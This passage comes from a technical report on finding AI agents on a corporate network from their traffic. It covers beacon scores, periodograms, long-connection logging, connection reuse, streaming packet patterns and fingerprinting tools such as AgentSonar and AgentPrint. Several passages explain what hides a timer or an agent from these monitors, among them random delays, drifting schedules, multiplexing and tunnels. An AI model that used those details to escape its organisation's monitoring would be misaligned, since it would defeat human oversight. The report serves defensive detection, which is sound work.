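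AC-Hunter then takes the highest of a pair's threat scores, which may be the beacon score or the long-connection score, and adds modifiers. The final score rises if few internal machines contact the destination or if it has only recently appeared on the network. RITA's settings also allow the score to fall when a destination is common or long established. This scoring suits malware detection, because a server that half the company has contacted for 90 days probably has a business purpose, but it is a drawback when looking for agents, because a popular model provider is also common and long established. A hunter looking for agents would do better to select the providers' server names first and then sort by the beacon score alone.

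The AC-Hunter guide advises treating connections that score above 98% as highly suspect and those below 80% as probably not beacons. These limits may not suit the four-part score, because the guide's score measures only timing and data size has a separate view. If the four parts are weighted equally, a heartbeat with perfect timing but wildly varying data sizes could lose a quarter of the total and fall below 80%.

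### Elastic's beaconing model

*Identifying beaconing malware using Elastic* (2023), from Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, describes a method that counts events instead of measuring intervals. Large organisations split their logs across many machines, so the two connections that define an interval may be on different machines. Counting avoids this problem because each machine can count its own records and the software can add up the totals.

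The model divides a period into equal time buckets, and records the number of events and the average bytes in each direction for every bucket. According to Elastic's *Network Beaconing Identification*, the default period is six hours and the analysis runs every hour. For schedules faster than one bucket, the model calculates

relative variance = variance of the bucket counts / mean of the bucket counts

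If events arrive independently at a constant average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their relative variance (the variance divided by the mean) is 1, whatever causes the delays. A fast timer produces a value near 0. For schedules with intervals longer than one bucket, Elastic uses autocorrelation, which compares the series of counts with a shifted copy of itself.

A half-hourly heartbeat shows why the model needs both tests. Over six hours, one-hour buckets would each contain two heartbeats, so the relative variance would be 0. With five-minute buckets, 12 of the 72 would contain one heartbeat and the rest none. The relative variance would be 0.83, which is close to random, so the model would have to rely on autocorrelation.

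The working agent's nine connections split into 4, 2, 0 and 3 over successive one-minute buckets, starting from the first connection. The variance of these counts divided by their mean is 0.97, very close to the value of 1 expected for random arrivals. Four buckets are too few for a serious test, but nothing in the counts suggests a timer.

The model also uses the CV to test whether the bytes sent and the bytes received vary little from bucket to bucket. It first discards the highest and lowest values so that occasional spikes don't inflate the CV. The beaconing score, from 1 to 3, is how many of the three tests (timing, bytes sent and bytes received) the traffic passes.

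The model flags a program that passes any one of the three tests. In Elastic's trials, the malware Koadic passed all three. Emotet checked in slowly and with a lot of jitter, but the model detected it because the number of bytes it sent varied little. A flag is therefore not always evidence that a program communicates on a schedule. Elastic has a separate alert, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*, for programs that score 3.

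The most useful difference for finding agents is that Elastic groups events by host and process name, using data from software on each device. It can therefore separate an agent from a browser on the same laptop even when both contact the same provider, which a sensor at the network edge can't do. Process names don't always identify an agent, though, because a home-made one may appear only as Python or another general-purpose program.

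Elastic's standard alert rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity*, also ignores some process names to reduce false alarms. These include java and curl.exe, a command-line download tool that an agent might well run. The rule also ignores rundll32.exe, the Windows program in which the model had found malware from the hacking group Nobelium during Elastic's trials.

### How many check-ins and how long a window

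AC-Hunter scores a pair as a beacon only if the pair has at least four connections. Four connections give only three intervals, which can easily be similar by chance. Beacon Huntress, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), looks for clusters of similar intervals. The example settings in SEI's *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress* require ten connections. If each run of the developer's hourly coding task opened one connection, its nine runs in a day would meet AC-Hunter's minimum but not the one in Beacon Huntress's example settings.

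A search without a high enough minimum number of connections can list harmless pairs alongside real beacons. *Automated Threat Hunting for Network Beacons Using Zeek and Math*, a post by the security consultancy QFunction, took a day of logs from a laboratory network and kept the pairs in the lowest 5% by standard deviation. Of the two pairs left, one was malware that checked in about every 6.5 seconds and had made 13,281 connections. The other had made five connections, which would have met AC-Hunter's minimum.

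A longer window captures more check-ins. Active Countermeasures' *Simplifying Beacon Analysis through Big Data Analysis* considers malware that waits between 30 and 90 seconds each time. The malware makes between 6 and 20 connections in ten minutes, as many as loading a single old-fashioned web page can make, but up to 2,880 in 24 hours. The company then counts the connections in two-hour buckets. The short and long waits average out to about 120 connections per bucket, so the graph shows a nearly flat line, which is evidence of a schedule.

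Agents' timers are often much slower than this. A half-hourly heartbeat produces four check-ins in two hours, 12 in Elastic's default window and 48 in a day. An agent that runs once a day produces only one run in RITA's 24-hour window, however regular its schedule. If that run opens several connections, RITA may have enough intervals for a score, but those intervals will reflect the activity within the run rather than the daily schedule.

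QFunction suggests collecting logs for a period such as 30 days to find slower beacons. A window that long creates problems when detecting agents, because users change schedules and close sessions, and a laptop may receive a new internal address, which starts a new pair.

### Laptops that sleep

A sleeping laptop leaves gaps in an otherwise regular series, but a few gaps have little or no effect on the MAD. RITA's sample output includes a pair with 25 connections and 19 intervals of exactly 1,800 seconds, the same spacing as a half-hourly heartbeat. The intervals differed by up to 41,422 seconds, or about eleven and a half hours, but the MAD was 0 and the older version of RITA gave the pair a score of 0.833. The output doesn't identify the program or the reason for the gap.

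These statistics are less stable for shorter series. In the developer's hourly coding task, only half of the eight intervals equalled an hour, mostly because the laptop had been closed. The median is still 60 minutes, but the MAD is 13 minutes and the CV is 0.45. One more one-hour interval would have reduced the MAD to 0 but barely changed the CV. Closing the laptop once can therefore change a day's score.

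Sleep may also lower the other parts of RITA's score. A laptop that is open for eight hours can't show the same consistency over a day as a server, and its hourly counts drop to zero every evening. An always-on agent on a server is probably the easiest for RITA to find.

### Programs that share a destination

Several programs on one machine often use the same provider, and an edge sensor combines their connections into one pair. Suppose that the heartbeat and the nine model calls in the table come from the same laptop. The task starts ten minutes after the 10:29:57 heartbeat and lasts less than four minutes. The combined log has 17 intervals in four hours:

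- seven heartbeat intervals of 1,795 to 1,803 seconds
- the eight short intervals of the task
- 600 seconds before the task and 974 seconds after it

The median interval is now 600 seconds, which neither program's timer produced. The MAD has risen from 2 seconds to 596, and the CV from 0.002 to 0.98. Because of one short task, the summary statistics no longer show the four hours of heartbeats, although the histogram still has a clear group of seven intervals near 1,800 seconds.

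Merging connections less than five minutes apart into runs recovers the schedule. The task then counts as one start, leaving nine intervals with a median of 1,799 seconds and a MAD of 3 seconds. This worked because the laptop was otherwise quiet. If the developer had used the same provider all morning, the heartbeats would have been merged into long runs of other traffic. Nights and weekends give a cleaner series if the machine stays awake.

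## Finding a hidden period with periodograms and autocorrelation

Interval statistics compare each connection only with the one before it, so missed check-ins and unrelated connections distort them. Frequency methods test thousands of possible periods, such as 29 or 30 minutes, and measure how strongly the connections cluster at one point in each cycle. This measure uses every connection in the log, so a few missed check-ins or unrelated connections barely change it.

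### Missed check-ins

If an agent wakes every 30 minutes for a week, but the log is missing a random 60% of the 336 wake-ups, the remaining 134 are 30, 60, 90 or more minutes apart. Their median interval is 60 minutes, the MAD is 30 minutes and the CV is 0.77. A hunter who ranked pairs by either measure of spread would probably miss this one, even though all 134 wake-ups still fall on the same 30-minute grid.

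In *MORTON*, Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020) measured how such losses affect malware detection. They added simulated malware lookups to real DNS logs, removed between 0% and 90% of them, and recorded how often each detector still found the infected machines. BAYWATCH, a frequency method from IBM, scored 0.697 on a scale where 1 means perfect detection at every level of loss. WARP, which looks for repeats in the sequence of intervals, scored 0.402. With nothing removed, WARP was more accurate than BAYWATCH, so methods based on intervals can work very well when the log is complete.

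Periodic traffic can also be hard to find in long logs. Haffey, Arlitt and Williamson, in *Modeling, Analysis, and Characterization of Periodic Traffic on a Campus Edge Network*, searched seven weeks of connection records from the University of Calgary for series whose intervals had a low variance. They found more than twice as many periodic series by searching hourly, daily and seven-week logs and merging the results as they did by searching the seven-week log alone, where outages, moving users and daily rhythms had obscured the rest. Their variance limit of 0.5 was also strict. If the limit is in seconds squared, it would have excluded the half-hourly heartbeat in the previous section, which varied by only a few seconds but had a variance of 11.

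### From connection times to a confirmed period

In *BAYWATCH*, Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) ran their method on more than 30 billion web proxy events collected over five months from a company with over 130,000 devices. *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2017), an IBM patent by five of the same researchers, describes what appear to be the same core steps.

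The software first divides the log for each pair into N equal bins. In the patent's preferred version, a coarse bin records only whether anything happened in it:

xₙ = 1 if at least one connection starts in bin n, and 0 otherwise

The same data can go through at several scales, from one-second bins over a day to one-minute bins over weeks or months. For each series, the software computes a periodogram, the squared size of the series' discrete Fourier transform:

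P(k) = (1/N) × [ (Σ xₙ cos(2πkn/N))² + (Σ xₙ sin(2πkn/N))² ]

The sums run over all N bins. k is the number of complete cycles that fit into the log, so it corresponds to a period of N/k bins. Geometrically, the formula wraps the log around a circle k times and adds up arrows drawn from the centre to each active bin. P(k) is large if the active bins bunch on one side of the circle, because the arrows point in similar directions, and small if the bins spread all the way round, because the arrows cancel.

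Random data produce peaks too, so the software needs a threshold. It shuffles the bins, which keeps the number of active bins but destroys any schedule, and notes the highest peak in the shuffled series. After m shuffles, the strictest threshold is

T = the highest P(k) in any of the m shuffled series

According to Daihes and colleagues, the original BAYWATCH study used 100 shuffles, and users can choose a slightly lower percentile. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023) applies the same test to electricity use and takes the second-highest value from 100 shuffles.

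Every frequency with a peak above T becomes a candidate. The software groups neighbouring candidates, discards impossible ones and checks the rest with autocorrelation:

ACF(τ) = (1/N) × Σ xₙ xₙ₊τ

For a series of zeros and ones, this score is the share of bins that are active and have an active bin exactly τ bins later. The patent requires the score to exceed a threshold. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) describes a related rule from an earlier algorithm, which accepts a candidate only if it lies on a hill of the autocorrelation curve.

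Neither test is enough on its own. *Robust Dominant Periodicity Detection for Time Series with Missing Data* (2023) points out that the periodogram has limited resolution and that power can leak from the true frequency into others, while autocorrelation alone can give false positives. In a one-week log, the periodogram locates a daily job's period only roughly, because the nearest alternatives to 24 hours (k = 7) are 28 hours (k = 6) and 21 hours (k = 8). Leakage occurs when the log doesn't contain a whole number of cycles. For example, an 11-minute timer completes 916.4 cycles in a week, so its power spreads over k = 916 and its neighbours.

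### A week of half-hourly wake-ups

Suppose a week of an agent's traffic is divided into 10,080 one-minute bins. The agent wakes every 30 minutes, and each of the next ten minutes has a 50% chance of containing a model call that opens a new connection. Counting the wake-up minute, an average half-hour has six active minutes. The median interval between active minutes is two minutes, which reflects the bursts rather than the 30-minute timer.

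The table gives the periodogram for the wake-ups alone and for the wake-ups with their bursts. The values for the bursts are averages, and the thresholds are estimates of the highest peak in 100 shuffles.

| Cycles in the week (k) | Period | P(k), wake-ups alone | P(k), with bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 30 minutes | 11.2 | 241 |
| 672 | 15 minutes | 11.2 | 29 |
| 1,008 | 10 minutes | 11.2 | 11 |
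| 1,344 | 7.5 minutes | 11.2 | 26 |
| 1,680 | 6 minutes | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Not a multiple of 336 | – | 0 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | – | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Without the bursts, the 336 arrows all point the same way, so P(336) = 336²/10,080 = 11.2. They also line up on a 15-minute dial, a 10-minute dial and so on, down to two minutes, the shortest period that one-minute bins can show. These extra peaks, called harmonics, are as tall as the one at 30 minutes, so the periodogram alone can't show which period is real.

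The bursts make the 30-minute peak more than 20 times as high. The calls within a burst are irregular, but they always follow a wake-up, so about ten busy minutes alternate with about twenty quiet ones. The calls therefore fill only a third of a 30-minute dial and mostly reinforce each other. They spread over the whole of a 10-minute dial and cancel, so the 10-minute peak stays at 11. The bursts also add a little noise at every frequency and raise the threshold, because more minutes are active.

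Autocorrelation then identifies 30 minutes as the period, because only 30 minutes has a peak in both the autocorrelation and the periodogram. As a share of its value at τ = 0, the autocorrelation averages 0.58 at 30 minutes and 0.46 one minute to either side, which is a clear peak. It is 0 at 15 minutes, and low and falling at 7.5 and 10 minutes. It has equally high peaks at 60 and 90 minutes, but the periodogram has none there.

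The agent that lost six in ten wake-ups would also exceed the threshold of about 0.2, since its 134 remaining wake-ups give a peak of 134²/10,080, or 1.8.

Other traffic to the same provider obscures the peak more than the agent's own bursts do, because it has no fixed relation to the timer. Even so, the peak from one connection every half hour would stay above the threshold until random calls filled nearly half of the week's minutes.

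Real calls come in sessions, which shuffling breaks up. The shuffled series therefore has too little power at long periods, and a person or agent working in sessions of several hours can exceed the threshold set from it without any timer. Office hours also produce a real 24-hour peak. So a candidate period of many hours is much weaker evidence of a scheduled agent than one of 30 minutes.

### Timers that pause or drift

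A timer on a laptop usually runs in stretches. In *Detecting periodic subsequences in cyber security data* (2017), Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte studied a similar pattern in 58 days of log-on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In their example, the stretches began during working hours, probably when a person logged on, and the computer then rechecked the person's credentials at fixed intervals.

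They also simulated series of 20 or 40 stretches, with random idle times averaging five periods in between. They moved each event by up to a fifth of a period and tested what share of the total power was in the highest peak:

g = highest P(k) / sum of all P(k)

When the stretches averaged ten periods, the test nearly always found the timer. With an average of two periods it was much less reliable, but still better than chance.

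The hourly coding task described earlier has short stretches, but it always returns to the same minute of the hour. Over five identical working days, it would start 45 runs, 35 of them at four minutes past the hour. If each run opened one connection, the peak at one hour would be about 0.12, twice the shuffling threshold of 0.06. Frequency analysis could therefore find a schedule that matched only half of the intervals.

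This works because the task follows a clock, so a late run doesn't delay the next one. Price-Williams and colleagues call this fixed phase polling. In fixed duration polling, each wait begins at the previous event, so delays accumulate and the events drift away from any fixed schedule. An agent that sleeps for 30 minutes after finishing each task would behave this way. Its peak in the periodogram would spread over neighbouring frequencies, and deliberately random delays would spread it further.

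Grouping traffic into time bins can hide a timer. A tool client that polls every second fills every one-minute bin, so the series is flat and shows no period. Koumar and Čejka, in *Network traffic classification based on periodic behavior detection*, avoided this problem with the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which fits sine waves to records at their actual times. They trained a classifier on each series' period and its packet and byte counts. It distinguished 61 kinds of traffic with an F1 score of 90%, where 100% would mean no missed or false identifications.

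The period helped, but it was not the most important feature. The result suggests that data sizes could help separate an agent from other periodic software, although none of the categories, such as antivirus programs, games and social networks, contained AI agents.

### How BAYWATCH and MORTON treat popular services

BAYWATCH's ranking could bury an agent that its periodogram had found. In the patent, half of the initial score comes from autocorrelation and half from dominance:

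dominance = number of intervals close to the detected period / number of all intervals

In the patent's example, the period is five seconds and the intervals are 2, 5, 3, 5, 10, 5, 5 and 3 seconds. Four of the eight intervals match the period, so the dominance is 0.5. In the half-hourly example, bursts break up nearly every 30-minute interval, so the dominance is close to 0. The score also rises for random-looking domain names and, as in RITA, falls for popular destinations, so a hunter looking for agents should take the candidates before the ranking step.

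Shuffling is also slow. Daihes and colleagues needed almost three hours to run BAYWATCH on about 700,000 pairs, or roughly 65 pairs a second. Selecting the providers' names first would leave far fewer pairs to test. A company with 2,000 laptops and ten providers would have at most 20,000, which would take about five minutes at that rate.

MORTON, their own method, took 70 seconds on the same data. It counts each device's DNS lookups per hour across all host names, then uses a neural network to classify the periodogram of a week's 168 counts. This can detect malware that rotates among several servers, because the lookups for any single host name don't have to be periodic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MORTON found 77% of the simulated beacons. BAYWATCH's lowest false-positive rate was 14.4%.

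MORTON would be poorly suited to detecting agents. Its hourly counts can't show periods shorter than two hours, so an agent that wakes every half hour would only add a constant amount to each count. Before counting, MORTON also drops the 500,000 most popular websites and any name that at least 3% of the devices look up, which would probably remove the main model providers.

### Combining all clients of a server

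On a university network, an address often doesn't identify one machine, because many devices share an address and laptops come and go. Overloaded sensors also lose records. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore ignores the source address and builds one time series for each server name, combining clients, protocols and universities. When a laptop changes address, its traffic is split across several client-server pairs but stays continuous in the server's series.

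The combined series is noisier, so Zhang and colleagues first apply empirical mode decomposition, which splits a signal into components from the fastest oscillation to the slowest. To extract the fastest, the software draws one curve through the signal's peaks and another through its troughs, subtracts the average of the two curves from the signal, and repeats this until the remainder swings evenly around zero. The researchers keep only this component, which should remove slow changes such as the daily rise and fall of campus traffic. They then use random shuffles, Fourier analysis and autocorrelation, as BAYWATCH does.

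In a month of real campus traffic, this method found 13,837 periodic server names, BAYWATCH found 10,841, and two other methods found none. The true number is unknown, so the extra 2,996 may include mistakes as well as beacons that BAYWATCH missed. The researchers left out *RobustPeriod* (2020), a more elaborate combination of periodogram and autocorrelation, because an unofficial version took a minute per series.

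The campuses contacted more than 500,000 server names a day, of which more than 15,000 were periodic. (This daily figure is higher than the monthly total above, so the two probably come from different data or settings.) To find the malicious ones, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security vendors, and updated it with analysts' decisions. The classifier passed about ten cases a day to the analysts, or roughly one in 1,500 of the periodic names. A search for agents has no comparable source of labels, although a list of model providers' names could partly replace one.

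Grouping by server name also discards information that an inventory needs. A 30-minute peak for a model provider shows that something contacts the provider every half hour, but not which agent, on which laptop, or how many agents there are. For malware, the server name is valuable because the security team can block the server and then look for the machines that contacted it, but the organisation probably already knew that its staff used the model provider. The method would be more useful for finding an unfamiliar relay or tool server that agents contact on a schedule. If internal addresses are stable, a hunter can then analyse each laptop's connections to that server separately.

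Combining traffic from several clients doesn't always make a timer easier to detect. Suppose that n laptops run the same half-hourly timer. If they all wake in the same minute, the peak's power grows with n². If each wakes at its own offset, as some OpenClaw and Claude Code jobs do by design, the power grows on average only with n. The noise from irregular calls also grows with n, so the peak stands out no better than it would for one laptop.

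### Tests on agents

All these results concern malware or general network traffic, and no published study appears to have tested these methods on AI agents' connections. Sohail scored simulated agent traffic only with RITA's interval statistics. The network studies that Canale and Soulis review mostly rely on other features, such as packet sizes and short-term timing. AgentPrint, one of the systems they list, achieved an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1 in identifying which agent had produced a recording.

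The closest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents may post. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), agents that run on OpenClaw typically check the site every four hours or more. Their posts are much less regular. Across 9,838 accounts, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts averaged 1.29. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents as irregular, counting comments as well as posts.

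*The Moltbook Illusion* uses irregular posting as a sign that a person is prompting the agent. Irregular intervals could also come from an agent that posts several times after each wake-up, as the half-hourly example suggests.

In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) tested for a four-hour cycle in 220,461 comments from 63.5 hours on Moltbook. Eziz represented each comment as an arrow pointing to its time on a four-hour dial, then averaged the arrows. The length of the average, r, is 1 if all comments fall at the same point in the cycle and 0 if they balance out around the dial. Here r was 0.0308, which is slight bunching but statistically significant in such a large sample. The periodogram had no clear peak at four hours, with p-values of about 0.5. For the periodogram test, Eziz used a baseline model in which activity carries over from one time bin to the next, which is a fairer comparison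 for bursty data than shuffling.

The test doesn't rule out timers in individual agents. Eziz combined all the accounts, which can hide a shared period if the agents wake at different times. Comments also miss some wake-ups, because an agent may check the site and post nothing. A network log could record that check as a connection, so a separate periodogram for each laptop and provider would be a better test.

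## Long connections and the traffic inside them

Interval and frequency methods both analyze when connections start, so a program that keeps one connection open gives them only one start time to work with. Some malware does this deliberately. Active Countermeasures' *Threat Simulation* lists long connections and regular check-ins as the two main ways to stay in touch with a C2 server. Agents also keep connections open, because opening a new one for every model call would waste time. Threat hunters can find long connections by their duration, but they need the sizes and times of individual packets to follow the activity inside.

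### Ranking by duration and by total time

Most web traffic runs over TCP, in which both sides exchange packets to open and close a connection, so a sensor can measure its duration directly. UDP has no such exchange, so most tools treat UDP packets between the same addresses and ports as one connection until nothing has passed for a set time, which is one minute in Zeek. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, runs over UDP. An agent's work that would appear as one long TCP connection could therefore appear as several short UDP ones, split wherever traffic paused for more than a minute.

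The basic analysis sorts the connection log by duration. In Active Countermeasures' *Long Connections*, a training exercise with about a day of logs, the longest connection lasted 86,222 seconds, just under 24 hours, and the tenth longest lasted about eleven and a half hours. All ten went to addresses in Microsoft's ranges, each from a different machine. A service built into Windows, such as push notifications, could easily produce that pattern, but an intruder probably wouldn't.

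Malware can stay off this list of long connections by closing its connection every hour and opening another. Active Countermeasures' *Identifying Long Connections with Bro/Zeek* therefore adds up the durations of all connections between the same two addresses. In the training exercise, ranking by this total brought a new pair into eighth place. Its 543 connections averaged only 103 seconds but totaled 56,057 seconds.

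The sum counts overlapping connections separately. If a browser holds six connections to one site open for the same 100 seconds, the total grows by 600 seconds. The 56,057 seconds may therefore represent less than 15.6 hours of contact, and a pair's total for one day can exceed 24 hours. An agent that makes several model calls in parallel could inflate its total in the same way.

Neither ranking is likely to put an agent near the top of a company's whole log. The developer's 10:04 run lasted less than five minutes, and even an hour of such runs would fall far below tenth place in the exercise. It makes more sense to filter the log for the model providers' server names first and then rank the laptops by total time. That would separate heavy users of a provider from occasional ones, although a person who chats with a model all day would also rank high.

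### Connections that the log omits or cuts up

Zeek normally records a connection only when it closes, so that every record in the log is complete. Active Countermeasures' *Threat Hunting Shorts* points out that if an attacker holds a connection open for three months, the log contains no trace of it during that time.

Two add-ons report connections while they are still open. Active Countermeasures' plugin, *zeek open connections*, writes a record to a separate log every hour, and the user can change the interval. Corelight's *Long Connections* writes one after 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 3 days, and then stops unless the user tells it to repeat the last step. It can also raise an alert each time. According to Active Countermeasures, older versions of RITA could not list open connections without its plugin.

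These interim records could also give a rough picture of activity inside a connection, because each one contains the total bytes so far. Suppose a laptop's connection to a model provider has sent 2.0 MB by 10:00, 2.1 MB by 11:00, 9.8 MB by noon and 9.9 MB by 13:00. Subtracting each total from the next gives 0.1, 7.7 and 0.1 MB, so the connection was busiest between 11:00 and noon. With a record every five minutes, a hunter could apply the periodogram from the previous section to the resulting byte counts. This follows from how the plugin works, but it is not an established method for finding agents.

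Zeek can also record one long connection as many short ones. To save memory, it stops tracking a TCP connection after five minutes without a packet, and starts a new record if traffic resumes. Active Countermeasures' *Fixing Bro/Zeek's Long Connection Detection Problem* describes a session of almost 19 hours in which the outside server paused for about 20 minutes between exchanges. Zeek recorded it as 42 connections with a combined duration of four seconds. Ranking by total time would have missed the session, although the repeated start times might have looked like a beacon.

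The company's remedy is to raise the limit to an hour, and it suggests that four or eight hours might be even better. However, the five-minute limit can help with finding agents. If an agent sends a heartbeat every half hour over a connection that stays open all day, the five-minute limit produces a new record at each heartbeat, and the interval methods can find the schedule. A one-hour limit would merge the whole day into one record. Keep-alive messages sent more often than every five minutes would also do this, even under the five-minute limit.

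The pieces are harder to recognise than whole connections. In *long SSH connection in conn.log*, a question to Zeek's user forum, Sven reported that one SSH login (a remote command-line session) had become five records, and only the first was labelled "ssh". The later pieces also lack the server's name, because the client sends it only in the opening handshake. A search for a provider's name would therefore find only the first piece, unless the hunter also matched the others by their addresses and ports.

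### How connection reuse hides model calls

A client and server exchange several messages to open an encrypted connection before the client can send a request. Programs therefore usually keep the connection open after an answer arrives and reuse it for the next request. For example, the server in the test system from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sent the model's answers in pieces over a persistent HTTP connection.

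How many calls share a connection depends largely on how long it can sit idle before the client or server closes it. If each of the seven model calls in the developer's 10:04 run took four seconds to answer, the log would contain the following, with times counted from the start of the run.

| Idle limit | Start times in the log (seconds) | Intervals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 0, 7, 12, 31, 238, 251, 263 | 7, 5, 19, 207, 13, 12 |
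| 5 seconds | 0, 31, 238, 251, 263 | 31, 207, 13, 12 |
| 1 minute | 0, 238 | 238 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | None |

The same work produces six intervals or none, depending on a setting unrelated to the agent's behaviour. With either of the two longer limits, the run alone would also produce fewer than the four connections AC-Hunter requires for a beacon score.

Because agents reuse connections, connection counts understate the activity of the busiest agents most. An agent that never pauses for longer than the idle limit could work all afternoon and leave one record, while an idle agent that wakes every half hour would open a new connection each time. Byte totals are a better guide to how much work an agent did.

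HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 can also hide individual calls through multiplexing, which mixes many requests and answers on one connection. The labels that separate them are encrypted, so a sensor can't sort the packets back into calls. Under HTTP/1.1, an older version of the protocol, a connection generally handles one request at a time, so an agent that runs four model calls at once needs four connections. A coding agent that splits a job among several helper agents could look like one long connection under HTTP/2 and like a cluster of simultaneous connections under HTTP/1.1, and the number of connections doesn't equal the number of agents in either case.

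### Ordinary programs with long connections

Many common programs keep connections open for hours. The last column gives the traffic that each would typically produce.

| Program | Why the connection stays open | Traffic inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Messages can arrive at any moment | Short messages in both directions, long silences |
| Push notifications | The server can alert the device at any moment | Almost nothing except keep-alive messages |
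| Remote desktop | The session lasts as long as someone is working | Small packets out for keys and mouse, frequent screen updates in |
| SSH login | The user pauses between commands | Keystrokes out, text in, irregular pauses |
| Tunnel to an outside proxy | It carries other programs' connections | A mixture |

Zeek makes an allowance for such pauses by giving SSH and the file-transfer protocol FTP an inactivity limit of one hour.

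An always-on agent that takes instructions through a chat service may also keep a connection to that service open day and night. In a ranking by duration, it would look like an employee who never closes the chat window. A tunnel makes an agent even harder to identify, because the sensor records the proxy's name instead of the model provider's.

### Streamed answers and tool pauses

A flow record contains only totals, so examining the traffic inside a connection requires a packet capture or a sensor that calculates packet statistics as the traffic passes. Either method takes far more storage or computing than a connection log, but it makes the steps of an agent's work partly visible.

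A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services send each piece as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. The server therefore sends the answer as a long series of small packets. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. A ten-second answer would consist of roughly 190 to 530 packets. A file download of the same size would use fewer, fuller packets and finish much sooner.

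The sizes of these packets once revealed some of the text, because a longer word made a larger packet. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, major services have since countered this by combining several tokens into one packet and padding it, for instance to a multiple of 32 bytes. The packet sizes now reveal less, but the traffic is still a stream of small packets.

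Tools interrupt the stream. The same study recorded custom ChatGPT agents at work and found a different shape for each kind of task:

- A web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary.
- A diagram tool produced some text and one call to an outside service, followed by a long silence.
- Image generation produced a short description, a wait and then a large burst of data.
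- A plain conversation without tools was fairly uniform throughout.

Those tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the pauses occurred while the user's browser waited for the rest of an answer. An agent on a laptop should look different, because it runs the tool on the laptop and then sends the result back with the conversation so far. A sensor would record a large upload, a short wait, a series of small packets, a silence while the tool runs, and another large upload. The silence may be hard to notice because many tool calls finish within a second. The repeated uploads are probably a better sign, because a person chatting with a model can't read an answer and type a reply that fast.

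### AgentSonar's score

Knostic's *AgentSonar* is a free program that looks for this kind of traffic on a single device. It determines which process opened each connection, gets the destination's name from the TLS handshake or a DNS lookup, and gives each process-domain pair a score from 0 to 1. Domains the user has marked as noise score 0, and agents the user has already identified score 1.

For everything else, AgentSonar estimates whether the traffic looks like calls to a language model. The score depends on:

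- how unequal the bytes and packets are in the two directions
- whether the packets are small
- whether the connection lasts long or streams data
- whether the TLS handshake is "programmatic", which probably means that it resembles a code library's handshake more than a browser's

It has no built-in list of AI services, so it could notice an unfamiliar relay that a search for providers' names would miss.

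Knostic's documentation gives an invented example of a ten-second connection with a programmatic handshake, in which 50,000 bytes are received in 300 packets and 1,000 bytes are sent in 10 packets. AgentSonar scores it 0.8. The table compares it with the website visit from the beginning of the report and an invented model call in which an agent sends a 100,000-token history, at about four bytes per token.

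| | Website visit | AgentSonar's example | Call with a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes received | 34,650 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Bytes sent | 831 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Received divided by sent | 42 | 50 | 0.125 |
| Average packet received | 1,155 bytes | 167 bytes | 167 bytes |
| Duration | 0.13 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

The website visit is almost as lopsided as the example, so the imbalance in bytes alone does little to distinguish them. Packet size and duration work much better. The example's 300 packets in ten seconds are also 33 milliseconds apart on average, within the range Pouryousef and colleagues measured.

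The example fits a short question with a long answer better than it fits an agent. An agent that resends its history may send far more than it receives, reversing the imbalance. Knostic doesn't explain whether a reversed imbalance also raises the score. If the score doesn't rise, AgentSonar could rate a chatbot higher than a busy agent.

Knostic publishes no figures on the score's accuracy, such as the share of agents it finds or the number of other programs it flags. Even a perfectly accurate score would show only that a program uses a language model, not that it runs the model in a loop with tools. AgentSonar can also analyse a copy of a whole network's traffic, but it then cannot identify the process that sent the traffic. Knostic's *Visibility and control over unsanctioned AI use* advertises that the company's commercial product finds agents on the device "rather than inferring from network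 logs".

### Identifying hosted agents with AgentPrint

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* reports measured results for its system, AgentPrint. The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools. They wrote 150 prompts for each, used an automated browser to hold the conversations, and recorded the encrypted traffic between the browser and the service.

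AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. This turns the recording into a grid of 7,200 numbers that preserves pauses and bursts. A neural network then learns which grids belong to which agent.

| Test | Known agents only | Other agents included |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |
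| Traffic with ChatGPT only | 0.824 | 0.812 |

The values are F1 scores. In the second column, some recordings came from 166 other GPTs, which AgentPrint also had to recognise as not on its list. The scores fell slightly, but these GPTs contributed only 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from the 50 known ones. In a company, the large majority of traffic would be unfamiliar.

Connections to other sites helped AgentPrint because some agents send users to particular outside services. AgentPrint performed worse on agents that mostly produce text. The researchers had already excluded GPTs without special tools, discarded short text-only conversations, and written the prompts to trigger each agent's main function. A mix of everyday requests would probably give lower scores.

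AgentPrint was also trained to recognise five kinds of behaviour: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to a link, and answering in plain text. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

### The 2026 benchmark of cloud models

Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether they could tell from traffic which model was answering. They sent each of 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times per model, and recorded the traffic, producing 60,000 recordings. They calculated 168 statistics from each recording and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the model.

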